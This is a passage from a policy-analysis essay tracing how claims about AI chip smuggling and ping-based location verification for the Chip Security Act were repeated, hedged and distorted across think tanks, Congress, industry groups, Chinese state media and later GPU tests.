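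*Scientific Misinterpretation and Information Laundering in U.S. Policy*, a conference abstract from August 2026, used language models to compare US policy documents with the scientific articles they cited. Think tanks were nearly twice as likely as governments or intergovernmental bodies to misinterpret the research, and their misreadings tended to favour their own positions. Government documents were then more likely to cite the reports that contained these misreadings. The researchers call this "information laundering". They also report that the Trump administration has stopped citing think tanks and now distorts science at about the same rate as think tanks do.

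This is the closest research to the chip cases, but its abstract gives a ratio without the underlying rates, so "nearly twice" could describe a rare problem or a common one. A language model made the judgements, and language models can also misread limited findings. The chip claims don't fit the pattern neatly either, because most began in think tanks, and CNAS and IAPS kept more of the hedges than the groups that campaigned with their work.

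A study based on citations will miss some hops. *From evidence to impact*, by Distel, Grimpe and Poetz, found both "hidden citations" and "token citations" in diabetes treatment guidelines. In a hidden citation, the text credits research without a formal reference. In a token citation, a reference appears but the text makes no use of it. If the same happens in chip policy, a report's footnotes will include some papers that had no influence on it and omit others that did.

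Some official documents cite research that does not exist. This is a cruder fault than misquoting a real source, because a reader can open a real source and recover the hedge. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes such documents from 2025 and 2026. South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated.

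### When is it fair to drop a hedge?

Some shortening is unavoidable. A witness at a congressional hearing usually has about five minutes, enough for perhaps 750 words, and cannot list every caveat in a 30-page report. A legislator who hears ten caveats may not know which ones matter. Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that a broad statement can be legitimate if the evidence supports it, because people want to know what a finding means for them.

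New evidence can also make a hedge unnecessary. In 2023, CNAS called large-scale smuggling "at least plausible". After several indictments and a guilty plea, a witness could drop "plausible" and say that smuggling was happening. Similarly, once developers had demonstrated the ping method on H100s, nobody needed to write that such a chip "could likely" take part in the exchange. But the demonstration did not settle whether the method works against a smuggler trying to defeat it, so summaries still needed to hedge on that point.

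Lack of time explains the missing hedges less well than it seems to. Moolenaar's sentence giving the range of smuggling estimates is 19 words long and takes about eight seconds to say. Epoch AI warned in a few words that its total of alleged diversions is "neither a ceiling nor a floor" on actual smuggling. There is even less need to omit hedges in written testimony. Alperovitch's seven pages had room for a sentence on how the proposed location check might fail.

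A summary is fair if someone who reads only the summary would make the same decision as someone who had read the whole source and any later evidence. Checking this takes three steps:

1. List the hedges in the source that could change the decision.
2. Find the ones that are missing from the summary.
3. For each missing hedge, look for new evidence that settles the point. If there is none, the summary is distorted.

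On this test, leaving out the warning that Brass and Aarne's cost estimate was rough is minor, because a higher cost would hardly change the decision. The phrase "proven technology" fails the test, because a legislator deciding whether to require location checks within 180 days needs to know whether those checks withstand cheating, and the H100 demonstration left that open.

How much a missing hedge matters can also depend on which decision the reader faces. The range that Mark Beall left out of his 2025 testimony mattered little for deciding whether the government should enforce its export controls better, but it mattered a good deal for choosing between tracking chips and restricting legal sales.

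## How does repetition add authority without adding evidence?

Repetition can make a claim seem more credible even if everyone who repeats it keeps every hedge. Someone who has read the claim in five reports may treat them as five pieces of evidence, although all five describe the same study.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true. A study then appears that supports it, and such a study is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the proper belief in three steps:

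1. Turn the 30% into odds: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43.
2. Multiply the odds by three for the study: 0.43 × 3 = 1.29.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 1.29 ÷ 2.29 = 0.56, or 56%.

A reader who never sees the study but reads five reports that restate it should still be 56% confident in the claim. But a reader who mistakes the reports for five independent studies triples the odds with each one, reaching 79% after the second report, 92% after the third, 97% after the fourth and 99% after the fifth. If the reader did this with a hundred such claims, they would be 99% confident in each, yet about 44 would be false.

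A restatement can still add evidence if its author would have noticed a mistake. Suppose a careful author who checks the study's reasoning would repeat a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time. That author's report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, which raises its probability from 56% to 66%. A report from a campaigner who would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true adds no evidence. So it is useful to ask how likely each document's author would have been to write it if the claim were false.

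### How many sources are five sources worth?

Most reports are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the sources' errors have nothing to do with one another and 1 if the sources always make the same error. If n sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, then

effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

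The formula for the effective number of sources comes from averaging their estimates. If each estimate has variance v (its average squared error, assuming no consistent bias), the average of n independent estimates has variance v ÷ n. Correlated errors cancel less, so if each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n. The effective number is the number of independent sources whose average would have that same variance.

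| Correlation r | 5 sources are worth | 20 sources are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.9, five sources provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones. That would raise the confidence of the reader in the example to roughly 59%, far below 99%. Fifteen more reports of the same kind would make almost no difference, while one independent test would nearly double the evidence.

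Nobody has measured r for reports about AI chips, so 0.9 is only an illustration. The formula also uses the same r for every pair of sources, whereas a literature usually has clusters of closely related papers and a few papers outside them.

### Why sensible people follow one another

Copying can be reasonable for each person and still leave the group badly informed. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private clue that is more likely right than wrong, and can see what earlier people did but not their clues.

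The first person follows their own clue. If the second person's clue disagrees with the first person's choice, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin. If the first two people both adopt, the third should adopt too, even with a clue that points the other way, because two earlier choices outweigh one clue. Everyone after that is in the same position as the third person, so no one can tell from their choices what their clues were. Economists call this an informational cascade.

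If each clue is right 70% of the time and the two options are equally likely at the start, about a quarter of these cascades settle on the wrong option. A hundred people who pooled their clues would almost never get it wrong. Because such a cascade depends on very few clues, a modest amount of new public information can reverse it.

Policy reports should be less prone to this than the people in the model, since an author can publish reasons as well as a conclusion. That advantage is lost when readers see only the conclusion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, but that doesn't mean 42 people separately judged that location checks work. Some members may have relied on the sponsors or on colleagues with more technical knowledge, as members of Congress often have to.

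The people in that model reason correctly from what they can see. In *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (2003), DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel instead studied people who treat repeated information as new, an error they called persuasion bias. They pointed out that to correct for it, a person would need to know where each informant got their information, and where those people got theirs.

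In a small example, Ana, Ben and Carla each have an equally good estimate of some number. Ana talks to Ben and Carla, who do not talk to each other. In each round, everyone averages their current estimate with those of the people they talk to. Eventually all three agree, but Ana's original estimate makes up 43% of the agreed number and the other two make up 29% each. This happens because Ana keeps hearing her own opinion back from Ben and Carla and treats it as new information.

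In this model, influence therefore depends partly on connections. A think-tank author who briefs congressional staff and talks to reporters could have more influence than a network engineer who has better measurements but few readers in Washington.

A third theory, from Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), adds emotion and reputation. It starts from the finding that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. The more often people mention a danger, the more plausible it seems, and so the more they mention it. Some people go along because they take others' concern as evidence, while others keep quiet about their doubts to avoid seeming callous or disloyal. Kuran and Sunstein called activists who deliberately set off this process "availability entrepreneurs", and their cases included the panic over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York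 State.

The surge of support for the chip measures in December 2026 resembles this account, because criticism of Nvidia over smuggling set it off, apparently without any new test of location checks. But the Super Micro indictment, which made smuggling easier to imagine, was also good evidence that more of it was happening. As for reputation, no member of Congress is on record as having hidden doubts about the technology for fear of seeming weak on China.

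### Do people notice when reports share a source?

Yousif, Aboody and Keil tested this in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). Participants read several news articles that mostly agreed, for example about the prospects for Japan's economy. The agreeing articles cited different primary sources in one version and the same primary source in another. Across four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the conclusion either way, even when they had just said that several independent sources are more believable than one.

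Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes offered a more charitable explanation in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022). Participants in the original experiments may have been unsure whether the different primary sources were independent. Two economists, for instance, might use the same government figures. When Connor Desai and colleagues made clear that the data were independent, participants gave more weight to several sources than to one repeated source. So people can discount repetition, but they need help recognizing when claims rest on the same evidence.

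Doubt about the sources can't explain a third set of results. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann paid participants for accurate numerical estimates and told them exactly how the messages they received overlapped. Many still ignored the overlap, while many others corrected for it almost perfectly. Errors became less common when the researchers simplified the problem or drew attention to the shared part.

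None of these experiments involved congressional staff, who know more about their subject than the typical participant but may have less time. The results suggest that a simple note on where a claim came from would help some readers. CNAS (2024) included such a note in a set of public comments, stating in a footnote that its 2023 smuggling paper "builds on" an earlier IAPS report, so anyone who reads the footnote knows not to count the two as separate discoveries.

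### The people behind the chip papers

The main think-tank papers on smuggling and location checks came from a small group. Six of them, published between October 2023 and June 2025, had eight authors in all.

| Paper | Authors | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| *AI chip smuggling into China*, October 2023 | Grunewald, Aird | IAPS |
| *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, October 2023 | Fist, Grunewald | CNAS |
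| *Secure, Governable Chips*, January 2024 | Aarne, Fist, Withers | CNAS, with IAPS |
| *Location Verification for AI Chips*, May 2024 | Brass, Aarne | IAPS |
| *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, December 2024 | Fist, Burga, Chilukuri | CNAS |
| *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, June 2025 | Grunewald, Fist | CNAS, with IAPS |

Aarne co-wrote both 2024 source papers on locating chips. Fist co-wrote both 2024 CNAS reports and both CNAS smuggling papers. Every paper in the table has Aarne, Fist or Grunewald among its authors.

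IAPS's web pages for the 2023 CNAS paper and the 2025 paper both disclose the connection between the institutions. In the December 2024 paper, CNAS also says that it "summarizes this previous work", meaning the January report. But people can easily leave out these disclosures when they talk about the papers. When Mark Beall told a House committee in 2025 about a study by "CNAS and IAPS", listeners heard two institutions named for one paper that two people wrote.

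The acknowledgements in the IAPS report on location checks show more connections. Brass and Aarne thanked Fist and Grunewald, as well as James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute and Gabriel Kulp, who later co-wrote two of the reports on verification. A year later, AI Frontiers explained location checks with quotations from Petrie and Burga and a graphic by Fist. Transformer also relied on Petrie and on IAPS estimates, and disclosed that Petrie's employer is a donor to its publisher.

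*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposed adding to AI chips a separate processor that could prove what the chip had done and limit what it would do. Aarne also co-wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a long report with 27 authors on checking compliance with international AI agreements. Its other authors include Reuel and Bucknall, who had led the catalogue of open technical problems, and Scher, who had co-written the feasibility ratings.

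This kind of overlap makes the papers less independent because people carry their assumptions from one to the next. Suppose Aarne had overestimated how well Nvidia's chips protect their secret keys. The mistake would probably have affected both the January and the May reports. It might also have carried over into the December paper, since Aarne gave feedback on it. The three reports would then seem to confirm one another even though they shared the same error.

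That is not evidence that Aarne made such a mistake. Few people understand both export controls and chip security, so they are bound to work together and read one another's drafts. Experience can also make authors more careful. The December 2024 paper kept hedges, while groups that shared no authors with CNAS or IAPS dropped them.

Counting datasets is also a better way to judge independence than counting reports or authors. Grunewald and Fist co-wrote papers on smuggling in 2023 and 2025, but for the second they added data by searching Chinese online marketplaces. GeoComply and FDD Action shared no authors with the think tanks, but neither published a test of the ping method. The unsigned implementation plan openly builds on the think-tank papers but also uses separate network measurements.

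Counted this way, the case for ping-based location checks up to the spring of 2026 rested on roughly four kinds of evidence: timings between data centres, the academic network studies, the demonstration on H100 chips, and opinions from people with chip design experience. That is more than one study, so comparing this literature to the five-report example would be too harsh. But the four kinds support different parts of the claim, and none measures how well the system works against an owner who is trying to cheat.

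### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

Opponents of the bill also repeated claims. Their best-known phrase comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group for American chip makers (SIA, 2026). On 3 March 2026, its president, John Neuffer, said the group could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". In the next sentence, he called the security features "complex, costly, and unproven" and warned that rushing to require them could damage global trust in American chips. He cited no failed trial, cost estimate or engineering analysis for either sentence.

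"Untested" and "infeasible" need different kinds of support. To call the technology untested, a critic only has to show that nobody has done the relevant tests. By March 2026, developers had demonstrated the basic exchange between a chip and a server, so "untested" was too strong for that part, but it was fair for use against smugglers. "Infeasible" is a prediction about engineering and needs a reason. Adding "potentially" makes the prediction easier to defend but less informative, since almost any new technology is potentially infeasible.

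CCIA and other trade associations, including the Consumer Technology Association, TechNet and SIA itself, used similar wording in a letter to a congressional committee. They objected to "untested technology requirements" and warned that the bill might not achieve its goals. Counting each signatory, and then SIA's own statement, as a separate judgement would repeat the mistake of the reader of the five reports. The signatures show how widely the industry objects, but they add no evidence from testing.

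The letter also includes a request for lawmakers to have experts from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, evaluate the proposals jointly. This evaluation would produce new evidence if it involved real chips and people trying to fool the system. It could also delay a requirement that the industry does not want.

The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, answered the letter by pointing to Nvidia's earlier admission that it could build a software check. It added that people have used GPS and measurements of network delay for decades. Nvidia's admission is useful evidence because it goes against the company's interest in avoiding a mandate. Its private assurances to Congressman Bill Foster would be useful for the same reason, if his account is right. But most of the people who used GPS and network delay over those decades had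 no reason to disguise where they were.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law gave more technical reasons for doubt. It argued that location methods can be "brittle and untested at scale", and that anyone can easily fake "asset-reported and topology-based" locations. Brass and Aarne used "asset-reported" for GPS-type methods and "topology-based" for methods that rely on cell towers or wifi routers, and they made the same objection to both. They noted that faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200. The shared terms suggest that the Center had read Brass and Aarne or someone who relied on them. If so, supporters and opponents of the bill were drawing on different parts of the same paper, and a reader of both sides' articles would have learned of only one technical source.

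A stronger version of the infeasibility claim predates the SIA statement, so the statement cannot be its source. In the summer of 2025, Asia Times quoted Joseph Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist who works on AI, as saying that real-time tracking "is simply not feasible at scale". Hoefer gave no test data, but he mentioned the infrastructure and international cooperation it would need, and the burden on companies of reporting false positives. The last point is well founded, since Brass and Aarne had also expected many honest owners to fail the check. But the bill as introduced did not require real-time tracking, and a server might be able to check a chip occasionally even if nobody can follow every chip continuously.

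Asia Times also reported that some IT experts disagreed with Hoefer. They thought Nvidia could already find chips using its own management software and each chip's serial number, much as Google tracks the processors in its data centres. But Google owns those processors and has no reason to deceive itself, so this comparison has the same weakness as the GPS one.

Other critics avoided the engineering question. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published shortly before the committee's vote, accepts that companies may have "valid commercial reasons" to verify locations, but objects that a government mandate would make foreign buyers suspicious of American technology. This argument could be right even if the checks work perfectly, and in some ways would be stronger if they did.

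Some companies disagreed with their associations. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which six companies told congressional leaders that the bill would make American chip companies more competitive. They expected location verification to speed up export approvals and increase sales. The letter weakens any claim that the whole industry considers the requirement unworkable, but the companies' sales expectations are not a test of the technology either.

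An interested party's statement can be weak evidence of whether a mandate is feasible. Suppose a trade association would oppose an infeasible mandate 90% of the time, and a feasible but expensive one 80% of the time. Its opposition then multiplies the odds of infeasibility by only 1.125, so a reader who thought infeasibility was 30% likely should now think it about 33% likely. The same reasoning applies to an advocacy group that would support the bill on national security grounds whatever the state of the technology. Readers learn much more from any test either group provides than from its position.

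### Which American experts did China's regulator mean?

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also used the feasibility claim. On 31 July 2025, it summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. Fortune (2025) reported the summons and the regulator's demand for supporting documents.

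Part of the regulator's reasoning, as Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, reported it in English, was that American AI experts had "disclosed" that the "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies of Nvidia's chips "have matured". The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers who wanted such features on exported chips. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, connected this to the bill that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May. In the full statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator names no expert or publication.

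A mature technology is one that a company could install, but the regulator's sentence about the experts did not establish whether Nvidia had installed it in the H20. Within days, translation had turned the experts' statement about what was possible into one about what was already in the chips. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted a press report in which the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" and that someone could shut them down remotely.

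The attribution changed as well. Asia Times wrote that the experts had "confirmed" the point, which implies that someone had investigated it. Ma and Wu (2025), in *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, repeated the regulator's sentence almost word for word but credited it only to American AI experts. Readers could easily have thought that the newspaper had its own American sources.

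On 10 August, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian (2025) cited *Secure, Governable Chips*, the CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, in a long article on how the United States could put backdoors into chips. The account is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The article also claimed that Bill Foster had said the technology was mature and entirely feasible. In the statement that Asia Times quoted, Foster said more generally that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

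This doesn't prove that the regulator had the CNAS authors in mind. The article appeared ten days after the summons, so its writers may have looked for a suitable American report in the meantime. Foster is a physicist with experience of chip design, so he could be one of the "experts". If so, the regulator may have counted him twice, as an expert and as a lawmaker.

Yuyuan Tantian accurately reported CNAS's finding that much of the functionality it wanted was "already widely deployed on various chips, including cutting-edge AI chips". But the examples CNAS gave were ordinary security features, such as those that stop iPhones from running unauthorised apps and let Google check whether its servers have been tampered with. CNAS presented these as building blocks and said that current AI chips had some components of the system it proposed, "but not all".

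The article leaves out two other findings on the same list. One is that the features need hardening before anyone can rely on them against an adversary. The other is that on-chip governance does not require secret monitoring or "insecure 'back doors'". The American campaign pages had also left out the finding about hardening, because it made location checks sound less ready. Omitting it served Yuyuan Tantian equally well, because a mature technology is more alarming as well as more useful.

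Chinese officials had some reason for concern. CNAS had proposed operating licences, under which a chip would stop working unless its manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed the licence. It had also suggested easing export rules for lower-risk customers in China if chip companies added security features. Yuyuan Tantian mentioned this suggestion, then called the American decision to allow H20 sales a cause for concern. This implied that Nvidia might have accepted such a bargain, but the article offers no evidence that it had. A House draft of the Chip Security Act dated 15 July, two weeks before the summons, even provided that nothing in the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch.

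The rest of the article describes what an attacker could do, such as building a circuit into the H20 that shuts the chip down after 500 hours of use. An unnamed expert from the Chinese security company Qianxin judged that such a circuit would be relatively easy to add during production. This engineering opinion does not derive from CNAS, so it is new evidence that a backdoor is possible, though not that the H20 has one.

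Ma and Wu quoted Liu Xinran, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who explained that outsiders would struggle to check for a backdoor in a short time because Nvidia keeps most of the chip's design secret and does not publish the code of its key drivers and firmware. This supports the demand for documents, but it also means that the experts Chinese media consulted had not verified the accusation.

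### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August, it gave a longer answer in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that most AI developers use.

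In much of the post, Nvidia argues against American proposals. It compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read users' messages, but researchers found serious flaws in it and it never caught on. Nvidia, CNAS and Yuyuan Tantian agreed about this history but drew different lessons from it. CNAS had used the example in December 2024 to show what a badly designed mechanism looks like, and Yuyuan Tantian used it to argue that the American government has a history of installing backdoors.

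Nvidia's denial does not rule out location verification. The company distinguished hidden controls from optional software that the user knows about and agrees to, such as "find my phone" features. A chip that answers pings with its owner's knowledge would not be a backdoor in that sense, although it would not be optional if the law required it. Nvidia's post did not offer an outside inspection of the H20, so readers could only weigh the company's word against that of the regulator's unnamed experts.

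A few days later, on 13 August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly been using tracking devices to catch people diverting high-end chips to China. Schneider and Zhang cite the report in *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?* and joke that China's security apparatus "was onto something". The report makes Chinese suspicions of secret tracking more reasonable, but it does not support the claim that Nvidia had developed a mature tracking function, because the officials had added the devices themselves.

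Schneider and Zhang suggest several motives for the campaign against the H20, including distrust of foreign technology and a wish to help Huawei sell its AI chips. They also suggest that Chinese officials hoped to push Nvidia into fighting the bills in Washington, and cite the company's post as an example of the result. If they are right, a claim about American chips travelled from the United States to Beijing and came back as a reason for Americans to oppose the bill.

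The summons is evidence for one of the industry's arguments. SIA and DQIndia both warned that a tracking mandate would damage foreign buyers' trust, and a major foreign government objected before Congress had passed anything. The summons adds no evidence on whether tracking works, because the regulator cited only American authority on that question.

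## Has new evidence borne the repeated claims out?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of what campaigners had said about location verification. Nvidia has built a version that it says covers more than 100,000 chips, and two researchers located a rented AI chip to within 44 km of its data centre. But no published test involved an owner trying to cheat, or measured how often chips that are where they should be fail the check in Southeast Asia, a region smugglers have often routed chips through.

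People have used "feasible" to mean three different things: that the check can be built, that it would hold up against a determined smuggler, and that it would improve enforcement. The new evidence is strong on the first point but thin on the other two.

### Nvidia's fleet software

The best evidence that the location check can be built comes from Nvidia. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that the company had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Nvidia had shown it privately but not released it. Customers would install it as an optional update, and it would rely on the chip's confidential computing features, which protect secrets held on the chip.

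According to TechInformed, Nvidia presented the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, as a service for monitoring the "health, integrity and inventory" of a customer's chips. It assesses location from server telemetry and communication delays, as described in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Avellar and Grunewald add that the delays are between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs. This is essentially the ping method that Brass and Aarne proposed in 2024.

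On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips over the internet) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The stated purpose was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool will let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them.

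Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, no list of covered models and no penalty for companies that decline. Nvidia also didn't say how many chips it has sold in total, so nobody can tell what share the 100,000 GPUs represent.

Until now, customers have chosen whether to install the tool, and smugglers would be unlikely to install it. Its use on the 100,000 chips is good evidence that the software runs on ordinary machines, but not that it would catch smugglers. The new requirement could test this better because it will reach some owners who would not have installed the tool voluntarily.

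Nvidia's tool may not work on older chips. Voltgrid News, relaying a Tech Times article, reports that the signed self-reporting the tool relies on works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. In December 2025, the company was still exploring options for earlier hardware. The H100, which developers used in the 2025 demonstration and which appears in many smuggling cases, belongs to the earlier Hopper generation. Nvidia has shown that it can equip new chips, but not yet that the same service can cover chips already in use.

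The basic version also arrived sooner than some specialists expected. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate that implementation could take as little as six months, while Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years for ping-based tracking. Nvidia had working software within seven months of the Chip Security Act's introduction. But nobody outside the company knows when it started work, and an optional service doesn't have to be as secure as one required by law to counter smuggling.

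### What Representative Foster's account adds

Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia appeared in MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, less than three weeks before the company's announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), the magazine noted that Nvidia's private acknowledgement went further than any of its public statements.

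The account is weak evidence by itself. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and benefits if people believe Nvidia can comply. There is no written record, and Nvidia has not confirmed the account.

It is also unclear what they were agreeing to. According to Newsroom America's summary of the article, the bill would accept facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based signals. An engineer could truthfully say that Nvidia was able to comply while thinking of the easiest option. Foster did not ask why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Asking might have brought out doubts about the tools' security.

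Nvidia's later conduct makes the account more believable but less important. Nvidia is about to require its customers to use location software, so it can evidently build it, whatever its staff said in private. The account is no evidence for Foster's next proposal, which would require someone to verify a licence to operate before an advanced chip could connect. The chip would have to enforce a rule, which is harder than answering a ping.

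### Tests on rented chips

Researchers outside Nvidia have also run tests on AI chips, mostly by renting them from cloud companies.

| Test | Hardware | Servers used as landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reported by Transformer, 2025 | Nvidia H100s | Google Cloud | The exchange worked; no distance or error reported |
| Tee and Happel, May 2026 | 24 Nvidia H200s | None | Picked out the right chip in 98.8% of single checks |
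| Alpay and Alpay, June 2026 | One Nvidia B200 | 168 public probes | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| Alpay and Alpay, June 2026 | One Nvidia V100 | 167 public probes | Within 270 km of the claimed site |

A location check must establish both which chip is replying and how far away it is. Existing designs use a secret key stored on the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that someone with physical access might extract this key, which GeoComply had called "unextractable" three months earlier. They add that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced physical attacks.

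Tee and Happel tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed serves as the chip's fingerprint. They ran it ten times on each of the 24 chips with each of two starting values, for 480 runs in all. They stored eight of every ten runs as a reference and used the other two to test whether they could recognise the chip. Taking the better match of two runs raised the accuracy from 98.8% to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

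This result is promising for identifying chips, but the method would be hard to combine with a timing check. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas the delays used to estimate distance last a few milliseconds. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 ms, the uncertainty in distance would be about 2,900 km at the speed of signals in fibre. Tee and Happel list a consistent running time among their requirements. They also note that nobody has tested whether the fingerprints stay the same after transport or at different temperatures, or whether they remain distinct among far more chips.

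Alpay and Alpay (2026), from two Turkish universities, measured the distance to rented chips in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They timed connections to the host machines from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices at known places. For the B200, the nearest device received a reply in 0.79 ms, which put the machine within 79 km of the device at fibre speed. Combining the distance limits from all the devices placed the machine within 44 km of where the cloud company said it was. The method also rejected all 11 false locations they tried.

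The V100's nearest reliable device was farther away, and its smallest circle had a radius of 298 km. For a server in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border, a reply that slow would be too slow to rule out China. A check with a reply as fast as the B200's could rule it out, even if the distance were calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum, which widens the circle's radius to about 118 km.

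A sparser measurement of a machine in Sofia used 30 landmarks, and its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That circle excluded Sydney and New York but not Reykjavik. Brass and Aarne had predicted that accuracy would depend on having landmarks nearby, and these results confirm their prediction with different hardware and network data.

One of the 169 devices that replied in the B200 test reported a time too short to be possible from its registered position, so Alpay and Alpay discarded it. The registered positions of public landmarks can evidently be wrong, and a regulator would need to verify those of its own landmarks. Alpay and Alpay say their guarantee "is not tamper-proof" and describe it as suited to cooperative hosts.

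Together these tests answer few of the questions that O'Gara and colleagues left open in May 2025: how accurate the method could be in the regions around restricted countries, how to keep false alarms low, whether the method would scale to millions of chips, and how it could work in data centres that are cut off from the internet for security. Nvidia's service provides some evidence about scale. The tests on rented chips add a few measurements of accuracy, but too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

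### From $1 million in total to $12.5 million a year

The repeated cost estimate now appears too low, though location checks still look cheap. In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that the whole system would cost under $1 million for several years. Avellar and Grunewald now estimate under $1 million for developing the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Three years of servers alone would cost $7.5 million to $37.5 million.

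The newer range matches the IAPS estimate that Transformer reported in 2025. That estimate assumed 100 to 500 servers instead of several dozen, and a higher yearly price for each. The upper figure of 500 servers is in line with research described by AI Frontiers, in which fewer than 500 landmarks were enough for good accuracy worldwide.

Avellar and Grunewald's footnote shows that a number can change meaning even within one organisation. They cite Brass and Aarne for both parts of their estimate, but Brass and Aarne do not estimate the cost of the firmware, which may well be less than $1 million. Transformer's mistake of applying the $1 million to firmware now also appears in a paper co-written by an IAPS researcher. In April 2026, Ansari was still repeating the 2024 total and the "several dozen" servers.

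The higher figure, $12.5 million, is the price of about 500 H100s, so it does not make the check unaffordable. Costs for other kinds of tracking can mislead here. An Infineon executive told Semiconductor Engineering that building in location tracking would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, but an extra $3, or even $300, would matter far less on a chip that sells for $25,000.

Neither IAPS estimate includes investigators to follow up the failed checks. The next assessment did consider them, and called the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

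### CSET's comparison of methods

That assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. They judged methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that an effective method has to meet all four criteria, and that only ping-based checks and physical inspections currently do. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

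Avellar and Grunewald had published their own comparison a month earlier, covering methods that could be in place within about a year. The two groups agreed on which methods were best but disagreed about some of the others.

| Method | CSET | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based checks | Meets all four criteria | High effectiveness, not yet used for export controls |
| Physical inspections | Meets all four criteria | High effectiveness, established |
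| Asking owners to send in chips | Falls short on security | High effectiveness, not yet used for export controls |
| Video inspections | Falls short on security | Medium effectiveness |
| Inventory management tools | Falls short on security | Not rated |
| GPS, cell towers and similar signals | Falls short on security | Not rated |

The clearest disagreement is over having owners send in chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. They argue that this would cause little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. But they warn that embassy staff would need training to recognise chips with swapped labels. This kind of security problem may have led CSET to rate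 the method lower.

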